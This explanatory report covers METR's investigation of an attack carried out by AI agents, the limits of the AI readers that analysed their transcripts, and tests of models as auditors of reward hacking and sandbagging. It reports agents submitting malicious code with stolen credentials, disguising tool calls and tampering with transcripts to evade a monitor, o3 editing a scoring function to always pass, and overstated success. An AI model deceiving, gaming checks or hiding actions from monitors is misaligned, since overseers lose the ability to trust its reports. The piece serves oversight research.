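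The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. One attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

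The investigators checked what they could, but the excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR acknowledges that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". It found no case of the AI readers lying, but can't rule it out. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the readers. Still, METR says the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI.

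The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. The agents wrongly believed that a model would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they worked on ways to fake them. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had successfully disguised, and all of these transcripts came from small experiments. Ghosh found that agents cheated less after a warning that a reviewer would read the transcript, but here the same belief led agents to tamper with the transcripts.

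The investigators arrived on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack, so their review does not show whether an auditor could have recognized the danger in time. An auditor connected only to the agents' official channels would have received none of these messages, so a random sample from its log would not have contained them.

A company can look for such gaps by working backwards from what its agents did. METR picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this, it concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The travel company could pick random bookings and check whether the auditor's log contains the messages that led to them.

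### Testing AI readers afterwards

Hall and Thompson tested how well models do this kind of work because METR had doubts about its AI readers. They returned to METR's MALT dataset instead of using the transcripts from the incident. People had already labeled two main kinds of misbehavior in MALT, reward hacking (cheating on a task) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, and mentions of those instructions were later edited out.

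Hall and Thompson tested two models from METR's original study and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every model recognized a case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the scoring function so that it would always pass. These transcripts were also complete, so the test provides little evidence of how well the models would judge a run in progress.

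Attempts to catch the remaining cases produced more and more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these models are unsuitable when it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is.

An auditor can help estimate how common violations are even when most of its flags are wrong. Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of real coding sessions, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about another 2%. If 2% of sessions contained a violation, an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 6.5% of sessions. It would miss a fifth of the violations, and only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. Correcting the flagged rate for these known error rates would still recover the true rate, since (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%.

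That works only if the company knows the error rates accurately. If the false-positive rate were really 6%, the same flagged rate would mean only 0.7% of sessions contained a violation.
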